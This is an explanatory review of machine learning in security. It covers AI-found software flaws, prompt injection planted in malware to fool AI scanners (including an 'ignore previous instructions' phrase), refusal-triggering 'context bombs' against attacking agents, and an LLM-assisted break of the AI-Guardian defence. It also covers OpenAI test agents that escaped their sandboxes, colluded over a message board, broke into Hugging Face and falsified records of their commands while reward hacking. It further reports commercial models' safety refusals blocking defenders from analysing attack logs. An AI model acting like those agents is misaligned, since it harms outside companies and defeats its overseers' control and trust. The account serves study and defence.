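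Models also give defenders less time to install a patch. Once a patch is released, an attacker can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* explains that an experienced professional once needed weeks or months to turn a flaw into a working attack, while models can do it in hours. Agents can even work from public clues that appear before a flaw is announced, the software researcher Anil Madhavapeddy argues, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). That would weaken the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready.

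### The PHP emergency

The discovery of two critical flaws in PHP in 2026 publicly tested these arguments. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, and the flaws involved memory errors that could let an outsider take control of a server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it. Calif, a small security company, began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on July 30, 2026, and found an exploitable flaw on August 11.

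PHP's developers and their partners then spent about two months on the fix, which required major changes to the language's core. They planned to release it on October 22 but did so a day early because details had appeared on a hacker forum on October 20. KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* reports that the FBI advised operators to take their sites offline if they couldn't update immediately. Several governments took sites down.

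The damage from attacks seems to have been small at first. The risk-intelligence company Dataminr had found no confirmed successful attack by the afternoon of October 22 but considered one "only a matter of time", according to *What is PHP?* (Adam and Volz, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Reuters he had seen anecdotal evidence of compromised sites. These reports cover only the first two days, when some victims might not yet have noticed an intrusion.

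OpenAI presents the case as a success for defenders, who, as far as it knows, found the flaws before attackers did. Tom's Hardware objects that without AI, nobody might ever have exploited them, in which case the search created the danger it was meant to prevent. But according to Adam and Volz, the security company Wiz reported the flaws independently. This suggests that a capable attacker could have found them too, so leaving them alone would have been safe only if no such attacker had looked.

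Security professionals disagree about what will happen as such discoveries multiply. The research company VulnCheck told Reuters that AI had helped double the number of flaws discovered in a year. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, thinks most of the flaws AI finds are exotic and difficult to exploit. Prince expects "a couple years" of weekly emergencies, followed by safer software, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is repaired.

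The evidence so far suggests that machine learning helps defenders more than attackers when software is well maintained. Mozilla can fix 271 flaws and send the repairs to its users automatically. Defenders are worse off with old, unmaintained software, because a model can find its flaws just as easily but nobody will fix them. PHP 8.1 and earlier, for example, will receive no official fix for the October flaws, so their users have to upgrade or find their own protection.

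## How do the two directions affect each other?

A company that uses a language model to inspect software or watch for intruders gives attackers another learning system to mislead. Malware authors now write text meant to confuse such models, and defenders have begun using similar text to stop attackers' agents. Models also help researchers break defences built for other models. But the skills that make a model useful for security work also make its failures more harmful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into another company's systems.

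### Hidden text for AI scanners

Security analysts often give suspicious programs to a language model, which can explain code much faster than a person can. The program's author controls what the model reads, so a malware scanner that uses a language model is exposed to prompt injection, just as an email assistant is.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to fool AI malware detection. In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded an unfinished piece of malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code. The malware contained a passage instructing any AI model to ignore its previous instructions and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The researchers tried the passage on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports a similarly crude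 attempt in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package included a message to scanners claiming that the code was legitimate.

By June 2026, some attackers were trying to make AI scanners refuse to read their malware. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of the Shai-Hulud malware containing text designed to trigger a model's safety refusals before the model reaches the harmful code. According to Tom's Hardware, a campaign called Hades used passages about biological and nuclear weapons for this purpose. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* analyses Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI tool abort or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS linked the malware with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

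Putting forbidden text in spyware so that a model refuses to analyze it works mainly against badly designed scanners. According to *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, the trick works on tools that feed the beginning of a file to a model without isolating it as untrusted data. It doesn't affect methods that match known patterns or watch what a program does. A scanner could also treat a refusal as a warning, since harmless packages rarely contain text about nuclear weapons.

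### Context bombs

Tracebit, a security company, used the refusal trick against attackers. It sells canaries, which are decoy files and passwords that alert the owner when someone reads them. In *Context Bombs* (2026), its researchers added a short text, which they call a context bomb, to a decoy password to trigger the safety refusals of any AI agent that read it.

The researchers built an imitation of a company's cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. They gave each agent a low-privileged login and told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Some runs used an account without decoys, and the others used an otherwise identical account with one context bomb, which the agents weren't told about. The 152 scored runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and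 DeepSeek 4 Pro).

| Result, averaged over the five models | No decoy | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Full compromise (administrator access and a lasting foothold) | 36% | 1% |
| Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |

Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without a decoy and in none with a context bomb. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any attack path fell from 80% to 22%.

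The text has to suit the model. Sensitive biological topics stopped Opus and Gemini. The Chinese models, which the researchers used through Chinese providers, stopped more often at politically sensitive topics written in Chinese. Most texts that caused a refusal on their own no longer did so when an agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens. The researchers therefore tested many candidates on agents doing routine work in a smaller simulation and kept only those that still caused refusals.

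The effect is large, but the samples for individual models are small. If the researchers divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each account. An agent with an 18% chance of success would fail all 15 about one time in 20, so a score of 0% doesn't mean that Opus can never succeed.

A more serious limitation is that the attackers didn't adapt. Tracebit has published its texts, so an attacker could filter them out, or use a separate model to read passwords and pass on only the useful ones. Tracebit also hasn't tested models whose safeguards someone has removed, which a serious attacker might well choose. It acknowledges that context bombs won't stop every attack and attackers will adapt. It also has a commercial interest in the results, because its product now offers context bombs as an option.

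A context bomb can still be useful if it stops only careless attackers. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) notes that the canary raised an alert whether or not the agent stopped. A defender who relies mainly on the alert therefore loses little when an attacker bypasses the refusal. However, the text may also stop the owner's own AI tools.

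### Using a model to break a defence

Language models can also help researchers test the security of other machine learning systems. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini had GPT-4 write the code to attack AI-Guardian, a defence against adversarial examples published at a leading security conference that year.

AI-Guardian hides a secret in the classifier. Its designers train a model f to label pictures normally, but to give scrambled labels when a secret pattern covers part of the picture. To classify a picture x, the system adds the pattern, runs the model and unscrambles the label:

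t(x) = M × x + (1 − M) × Z

label = P⁻¹(f(t(x)))

M is a mask that marks which pixels to keep, Z is the pattern that replaces the others, and P is the scrambling of the labels, which might turn every 3 into a 7. The designers assumed that an attacker could study f and query the finished system, but wouldn't know M, Z or P. Carlini's attack on a classifier of handwritten digits recovers them one at a time:

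1. **The mask.** The attacker submits a blank picture, then a series of pictures that each differ from it in one pixel. If the scores stay the same, the mask covers that pixel. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels takes 785 queries.
2. **The scrambling.** Using f alone, the attacker measures how easily a small change turns each digit into each of the others. Training on the secret pattern has made the scrambled label unusually easy to reach, so the easiest change reveals P.
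3. **The pattern.** The attacker starts with a guess for Z and follows the gradient until the guess produces the same scores as the real system.

Carlini tested each step on 100 models and recovered the secret every time. With the secrets known, an attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the claimed 98% to 8%.

GPT-4 wrote the code from instructions in English, usually in under a minute per request. Carlini supplied the ideas and fixed simple bugs by hand. GPT-4 also implemented several of his early ideas that were wrong. Its replies never included a clarifying question when an instruction was unclear, and it kept repeating errors he had already corrected. Carlini, who had broken many defences before, was sure he could have written the code faster himself.

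The defence Carlini chose was also easy to break. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when the attacker could change each pixel by twice its full range, which showed that their test was faulty. He could tell from this that the defence would fail, and chose it partly for that reason.

*AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, measures whether an agent can break published defences without human guidance. One agent broke 75% of homework-style exercises but only 13% of real defences. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. The gap between exercises and real defences suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working with untidy research code, which newer models probably handle better.

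Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used attack programs that researchers still had to adapt to each defence. Models now do much of the coding and searching, while people mostly still decide what to attack and whether the test is fair.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

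However, the sandboxes shared a service for installing software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other messages on this service, and from July 8 they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials accidentally exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Between July 11 and 13, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers' worker processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

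METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the agents worked together. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never found the board.

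Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Hugging Face initially saw the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which reached the same conclusion. METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags for their tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

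METR's explanation is more convincing because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems. METR also understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents were trying to evade, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared service to communicate. The alarm was correct, but the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July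 7.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. METR did not check OpenAI's claims about earlier events or its plans to prevent another incident.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score, and says researchers have known about the problem for at least a decade. A weaker model with an impossible task might have submitted a wrong answer or searched the web for the right one. These agents could find unknown flaws in software, so reward hacking led to a break-in at another company. In the earlier formula for expected loss, greater skill at breaking into computers increases the damage per failure even if the failure rate stays the same.

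### Hijacked or acting unprompted

A hijacked model follows an outsider's instructions. Cline's model, for example, could be hijacked through a problem report. But in the Hugging Face incident, nobody outside OpenAI gave the agents instructions, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

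The defences that help depend on whether the attack comes from hostile text or from the model itself. CaMeL protects an agent from hostile text by letting only a trusted model plan its actions, but this gives no protection if the trusted model plans the attack. Restrictions enforced by ordinary software can still stop a harmful action, whoever planned it. However, the OpenAI agents also attacked the software that was meant to restrict them, so a sandbox for such a model has to withstand attacks from the inside.

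The message board makes the distinction somewhat less clear. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that were active on the board before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. An agent that abandons its task after reading another agent's message is much like a victim of prompt injection, although no person wrote the message. An outsider who gained access to such a board could presumably steer many agents at once.

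### Where the tools carry over

Some methods from ML for security already help people investigate misbehaving models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone had identified the attacker, reports that a language model sorting the company's security alerts helped reveal the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually have taken days. METR also used models to search the OpenAI agents' transcripts, spending about $400,000 in credits over six days.

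METR's experience also shows why people still had to check the results. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions by displaying one command while running another. A model searching for such falsification found clear evidence in 96 transcripts but missed other cases, including one involving the agent that started the message board. METR calls the AI agents it used for analysis "often-unreliable".

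Skill at finding flaws can also improve the ordinary software around a model. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to JFrog, which makes the software-installation service, and helped test the repairs. OpenAI is now using its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses and adding decoys to detect agents that go where they shouldn't. These established security methods work whether the intruder is a person, a hijacked model or a model acting unprompted.

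The same progress helps much less with the model's own weaknesses. Once a program has confirmed a memory error, a developer can repair the faulty line. Carlini could confirm just as easily that he had broken AI-Guardian, but that didn't give him a better defence. Faster attacks help researchers discard bad defences sooner, which would have saved image researchers a lot of time. They don't show how to build a good one, and He and colleagues found that training on a larger collection of automated attacks could even leave a model less secure.

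Safety refusals can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, whose parameters are public, and ran it on its own computers. The agents that had attacked Hugging Face were running without the usual safeguards, so they did not face the same obstacle.

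AI companies can reduce this problem by making exceptions for people they have verified as defenders. Tracebit had an exception for its tests with Opus, but safeguards still prevented it from testing Anthropic's Fable model. A broader exception would help more investigators, but would also do more harm if an attacker obtained it.

Some abilities that developers want for security work also increase the risk. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, which both help with long, difficult tasks. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. During training, the model had sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks by exploiting its surroundings, and this behaviour became more common.

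OpenAI reports from its own preliminary experiments that the instructions and software used in its Codex product can reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the rate with its usual research set-up. This suggests that much of the danger depends on how a company deploys a model. Companies still have to remove some safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability, so their test environments need to be secure enough to contain the model without those safeguards.

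## Who decides what gets studied?

Reviewers, funders and AI companies all influence what researchers study in both directions, but none of them sets the agenda alone. What current models can do also affects researchers' choices. Machine learning has become one of the largest topics at the main security conferences. At least one leading researcher has switched from attacking models to using them to find software flaws, but paper counts don't yet show that many others have followed.

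### Counting papers in each direction

The four main computer security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Apruzzese and colleagues counted the papers on ML security at these conferences from 2019 to 2021. They took papers from sessions on machine learning, scanned the titles and abstracts of the rest, and kept only those that presented attacks on learning systems or defences against such attacks.

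| Year | All papers | Related to ML security | Attacks and defences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 435 | 30 | 23 (5.3%) |
| 2020 | 470 | 35 | 24 (5.1%) |
| 2021 | 644 | 66 | 41 (6.4%) |

The number of papers on attacks and defences rose by 78% in two years. But the conferences published 48% more papers overall, so the subject's share grew only slightly. The last column leaves out some related work, such as papers on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The count also ends before ChatGPT appeared.

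By 2025, "ML/AI/LLM Security" was the largest topic at NDSS among both accepted and rejected papers (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025, *NDSS’25 Statistics*). That label doesn't separate the two directions, and some papers belong to both. For example, one paper on NDSS's list of accepted papers (NDSS Symposium, 2026) is about how function inlining, a routine step in compiling a program, affects machine learning tools that analyse compiled code. These tools use machine learning for security, and studying their weaknesses is part of securing machine learning.

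A review by Evertz and colleagues separates the two directions. It covers 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the work, drawn from the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Judging by how the review groups its references, about 38 papers study the security or safety of language models, and another 33 or 34 use the models for tasks such as finding flaws, repairing them and writing safer code. The split is nearly even, but ML security would probably have a larger share at the security conferences alone, because software engineers have more reason to study flaws in code than jailbreaks.

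Paper counts from the main conferences also miss most of the work on agents that do security tasks. The 2026 survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* covers 100 papers published in 73 venues between 2023 and March 2026. The four main security conferences published at most seven of them.

It is harder to measure how far attacks on language models have replaced adversarial examples as a research subject. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) analyses 932 papers on language model attacks and safety from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. Evans had projected more papers than that on adversarial examples for 2018 alone. But the 932 papers come from a database run by the company Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its inclusion rules, so the comparison can't show which subject is larger.

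A narrower review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), gives some evidence of a shift. It covers attacks on models that work with tables of data, such as records of network traffic. It describes a recent relative decline in this research and suggests that researchers turned to large general-purpose models instead. The review includes only 53 papers, so a few research groups changing subject could explain the decline.

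### Attacks, defences and the venues that publish them

Researchers at security conferences publish many more attacks than defences. Only 24 of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues included were about defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited by 16 surveys, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

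That ratio depends heavily on the choice of surveys. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the surveys cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one survey of black-box attacks would lower this to 1.10, and leaving out one on certified defences would raise it to 1.92.

In Zhang's sample, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one at security venues (189 to 90), but only slightly at AI venues (332 to 297). Attacks were more common at all four main security conferences, with a ratio of 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. The leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had slightly more defences than attacks. Computer vision conferences were an exception among AI venues, with 17 attack papers for every defence paper at ECCV.

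The two fields' different traditions may explain much of this. Security researchers have long earned credit for breaking systems that others trusted. Machine learning researchers more often propose a method and show that it scores better than earlier ones, and a defence fits that format well.

Researchers working across the two fields have also created their own meetings. The AISec workshop dates from 2008, and the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) from 2023. Organisers of a specialist meeting can find reviewers who know the field's common mistakes. Zhang's sample includes three SaTML surveys, and two of them criticise how researchers test attacks. The title of one uses the phrase "Rushing Nowhere" to describe research on membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in a model's training data.

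The main conferences have become more specialised too. According to ACM CCS's *call for papers*, each of its tracks operates as a separate mini-conference with its own chairs and reviewers. ACM CCS's *Program Schedule Overview* (2025) lists sessions on machine learning and security, and others that combine language models with web security. Separate tracks help a paper reach experts, but they may make it easier for researchers in one direction to overlook work in the other.

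Practitioners have different standards from academic reviewers. At [un]prompted, a 2026 conference on AI and security, Carlini showed that he could find unknown flaws by giving a coding agent a short, simple instruction. A reviewer might have complained that the method wasn't new, but people who defend software cared more that it worked.

### What reviewers reward

Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences because the standard of proof is lower. A researcher can demonstrate an attack by making one version of one model fail under favourable conditions, but to publish a defence they have to show that it withstands every attack a reviewer can think of and that it doesn't make the model less useful. Researchers can also use an old technique to attack each new model and publish that as a new result.

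One objection is that researchers in a young field need to learn how systems fail before protecting them. Zhang accepts this for new subjects, but points out that the gap persisted as the field grew and was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, though Zhang attributes this to the delay before surveys cite recent papers.

A newer subject doesn't show the same gap. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) covers research on robots and other machines that large models control. By August 15, 2026, it had collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, nearly all from 2024 or later. Researchers in that area have evidently been able to publish defences almost from the start.

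Another objection is that companies have many defences that never appear in papers. An outsider who breaks a product can publish the result, but the company has little reason to explain how it fixed the problem. Some protections also require engineering that a university can't do, such as redesigning hardware. Zhang agrees that this may explain part of the gap, but replies that other researchers can't examine or build on private defences.

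Publishing more defences would help only if they worked, and in his 2022 talk Carlini complained that the field couldn't stop publishing defences that "are broken by undergrads". He said researchers had become very good at testing defences properly when they tried hard. He asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

Reviewers often don't have time to test a defence thoroughly. NDSS Symposium's *NDSS’25 Insights* (2025), by the programme co-chair Christina Pöpper, reports that submissions rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025. The 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, or about 22 each. Carlini once estimated that he could test a defence for an image classifier in two days. At that rate, a reviewer would need about nine working weeks to test 22 such defences. Most papers don't contain one, but with so many papers to review, a reviewer is likely to rely on the designers'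 own tests.

Pöpper suspects that some of the growth in submissions has nothing to do with AI. A Chinese ranking had just upgraded NDSS to a top-tier venue, which probably attracted more authors from China.

Reviewers can also be strict about the wrong things. Apruzzese and colleagues object that reviewers may reject a defence because it assumes the attacker doesn't know everything about the system. One of their own reviewers warned against encouraging defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know about them. They replied that a defence against a likely attacker can still be useful, even if a fully informed one could beat it.

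Benchmarks make a reviewer's job easier because they reduce a claim to a number. Eighty per cent of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed used them. A researcher who raises a classifier's robust accuracy by two points can show exactly what has improved, but there is no comparable score for a study of the tricks that phishers use. This difference probably helped keep attention on small changes to images after Gilmer and colleagues had questioned the threat model.

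Without a shared test, readers can't tell which defence is better. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) found that the number of papers on backdoor defences had increased notably since 2021, but that researchers had no common framework for evaluating these defences and reported incomplete results.

### Experiments that others can't repeat

Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on language models and found that 53 left out details, such as the version, needed to identify the exact model used. None of the 53 discussed this problem. Without these details, the experiments are hard to repeat because companies often update their models.

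An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the version of the model. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and ran 1,000 attacks designed to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. If a company switched from the more vulnerable version to the other during a study, a useless defence could appear to prevent most of the attacks that had been succeeding.

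Published parameters don't solve the problem by themselves. Many people run compressed copies of open models, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. Evertz and colleagues tested two copies of CodeLlama from different distributors, both compressed to four bits per parameter. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time against one and 58% against the other.

Checking results is also slow, even when researchers share their code. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking whether others could reproduce the work in nearly 750 papers on AI in security, published at the four main conferences between 2013 and 2022. ACM CCS offers to examine the code and data behind accepted papers, but authors don't have to submit them.

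### Money and access

DARPA has paid for research in both directions. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, funded defences for machine learning and tools for testing them. In 2023 it launched the AI Cyber Challenge, which offered millions of dollars in prizes for systems that automatically find software flaws. These programmes reflect the wider change in interest, but two programmes are too few to show that funding caused it.

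Governments also influence research by creating specialist institutes. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute uses cyber ranges to measure how well models can attack other systems, so the government now tests models' skill at ML for security. Such institutes can get access that most academics don't have. For example, the UK institute tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting the model's release.

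AI companies have even more control because they own the strongest models. They can decide who gets early access, which safeguards to switch off and what a researcher may publish about the results. Their restrictions can also stop outside research, as when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model prevented Tracebit from testing context bombs on it.

Companies also employ many of the people who study their products. The keynote speakers at AISec (2025) included an OpenAI researcher and a professor who also worked for Google, and Carlini left Google for Anthropic. These examples show how closely academics and companies work together, though not how many academics have moved to industry. One advantage is that Nasr and colleagues could draw on staff from three competing laboratories to test 12 defences. The disadvantage is that some of these companies' best-qualified critics now depend on them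 for a salary and for access to models.

Money affects what researchers can study even when a model is publicly available. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), a podcast interview from March, Carlini said his team had used the same production model that Anthropic sells to everyone. But he had run it on every Linux kernel file that looked interesting, five or ten times each, without paying for the tokens. A university group could repeat the method on one project but might struggle to afford it on that scale.

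### Carlini's change of direction

Carlini became interested in security through penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. He then spent years attacking machine learning models. In the interview, he said that for a long time this was "the only thing you could do" because the models were "too dumb" to help with security. He meant skilled work such as finding flaws, since spam filters had used machine learning for decades. In the year or so before the interview, models had become good enough to find bugs that people cared about.

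He asked the model for an input that would trigger a memory error, and a computer checked the result. For a large project, he ran the model many times, suggesting a different starting file each time.

This work gives much clearer results than research on jailbreaks, which Rando and colleagues describe as hard to define and evaluate. Anthropic sent Mozilla 122 inputs that crashed Firefox, and Mozilla confirmed that every one revealed a bug, although most were less serious than the 22 flaws Anthropic announced. That certainty could easily attract a researcher who has spent years arguing about whether a defence works.

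Carlini gave a simpler reason: he likes finding bugs. Anthropic pays him to find them partly because it wants to know what its models can do and whether they could cause harm. The company also sells a security tool based on Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the work too.

He still works on ML security. In the days before the interview, he had been rerunning his earlier experiment in which agents try to break published machine learning defences. In late 2024 he had restricted the agents to editing six files and running three commands, because they damaged the machine when they had more freedom. The newer models were trying to start background jobs so that they could read code while they waited. Better models had therefore helped him with both research directions.

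### Is flaw finding drawing researchers away?

Interest in finding flaws appears to be growing quickly. Carlini said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all developing tools to find flaws or propose patches. One of the podcast's hosts reported that by March 19, 2026, the Chrome browser's bug programme had received over twice as many submissions as in all of February. Mozilla had also recorded its busiest month for security bugs in two years, even excluding those Anthropic found.

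But most of these newcomers probably didn't come from ML security. People who report browser bugs were often looking for software flaws already and have adopted a better tool. Carlini himself had returned to an old interest. To find out whether flaw finding is taking people away from ML security, someone would have to track what individual researchers publish from year to year. The studies described here only count papers, so they can't show whether a researcher left ML security or came from elsewhere.

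The paper counts also show that parts of ML security are still growing. The survey of embodied agents found 21 attack records from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. NDSS's figures for 2025 are less informative, because researchers wrote those papers before language models became so good at finding flaws. Any large movement of researchers should be easier to see in the 2026 and 2027 conference programmes.

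Rapid progress may also make flaw finding less attractive to academics. On the podcast, the speakers joked that "all of the fun problems are gone", leaving researchers to wait for the next model. Researchers often build elaborate software around a model to help it with a task, then find that the next model works better without it. Carlini described a scientific benchmark from Princeton on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 40%. When he replaced the benchmark's software with Anthropic's standard coding agent, the score rose to about 92%. A doctoral student could spend two years improving such software, only for a new model to make it obsolete before the thesis is finished.
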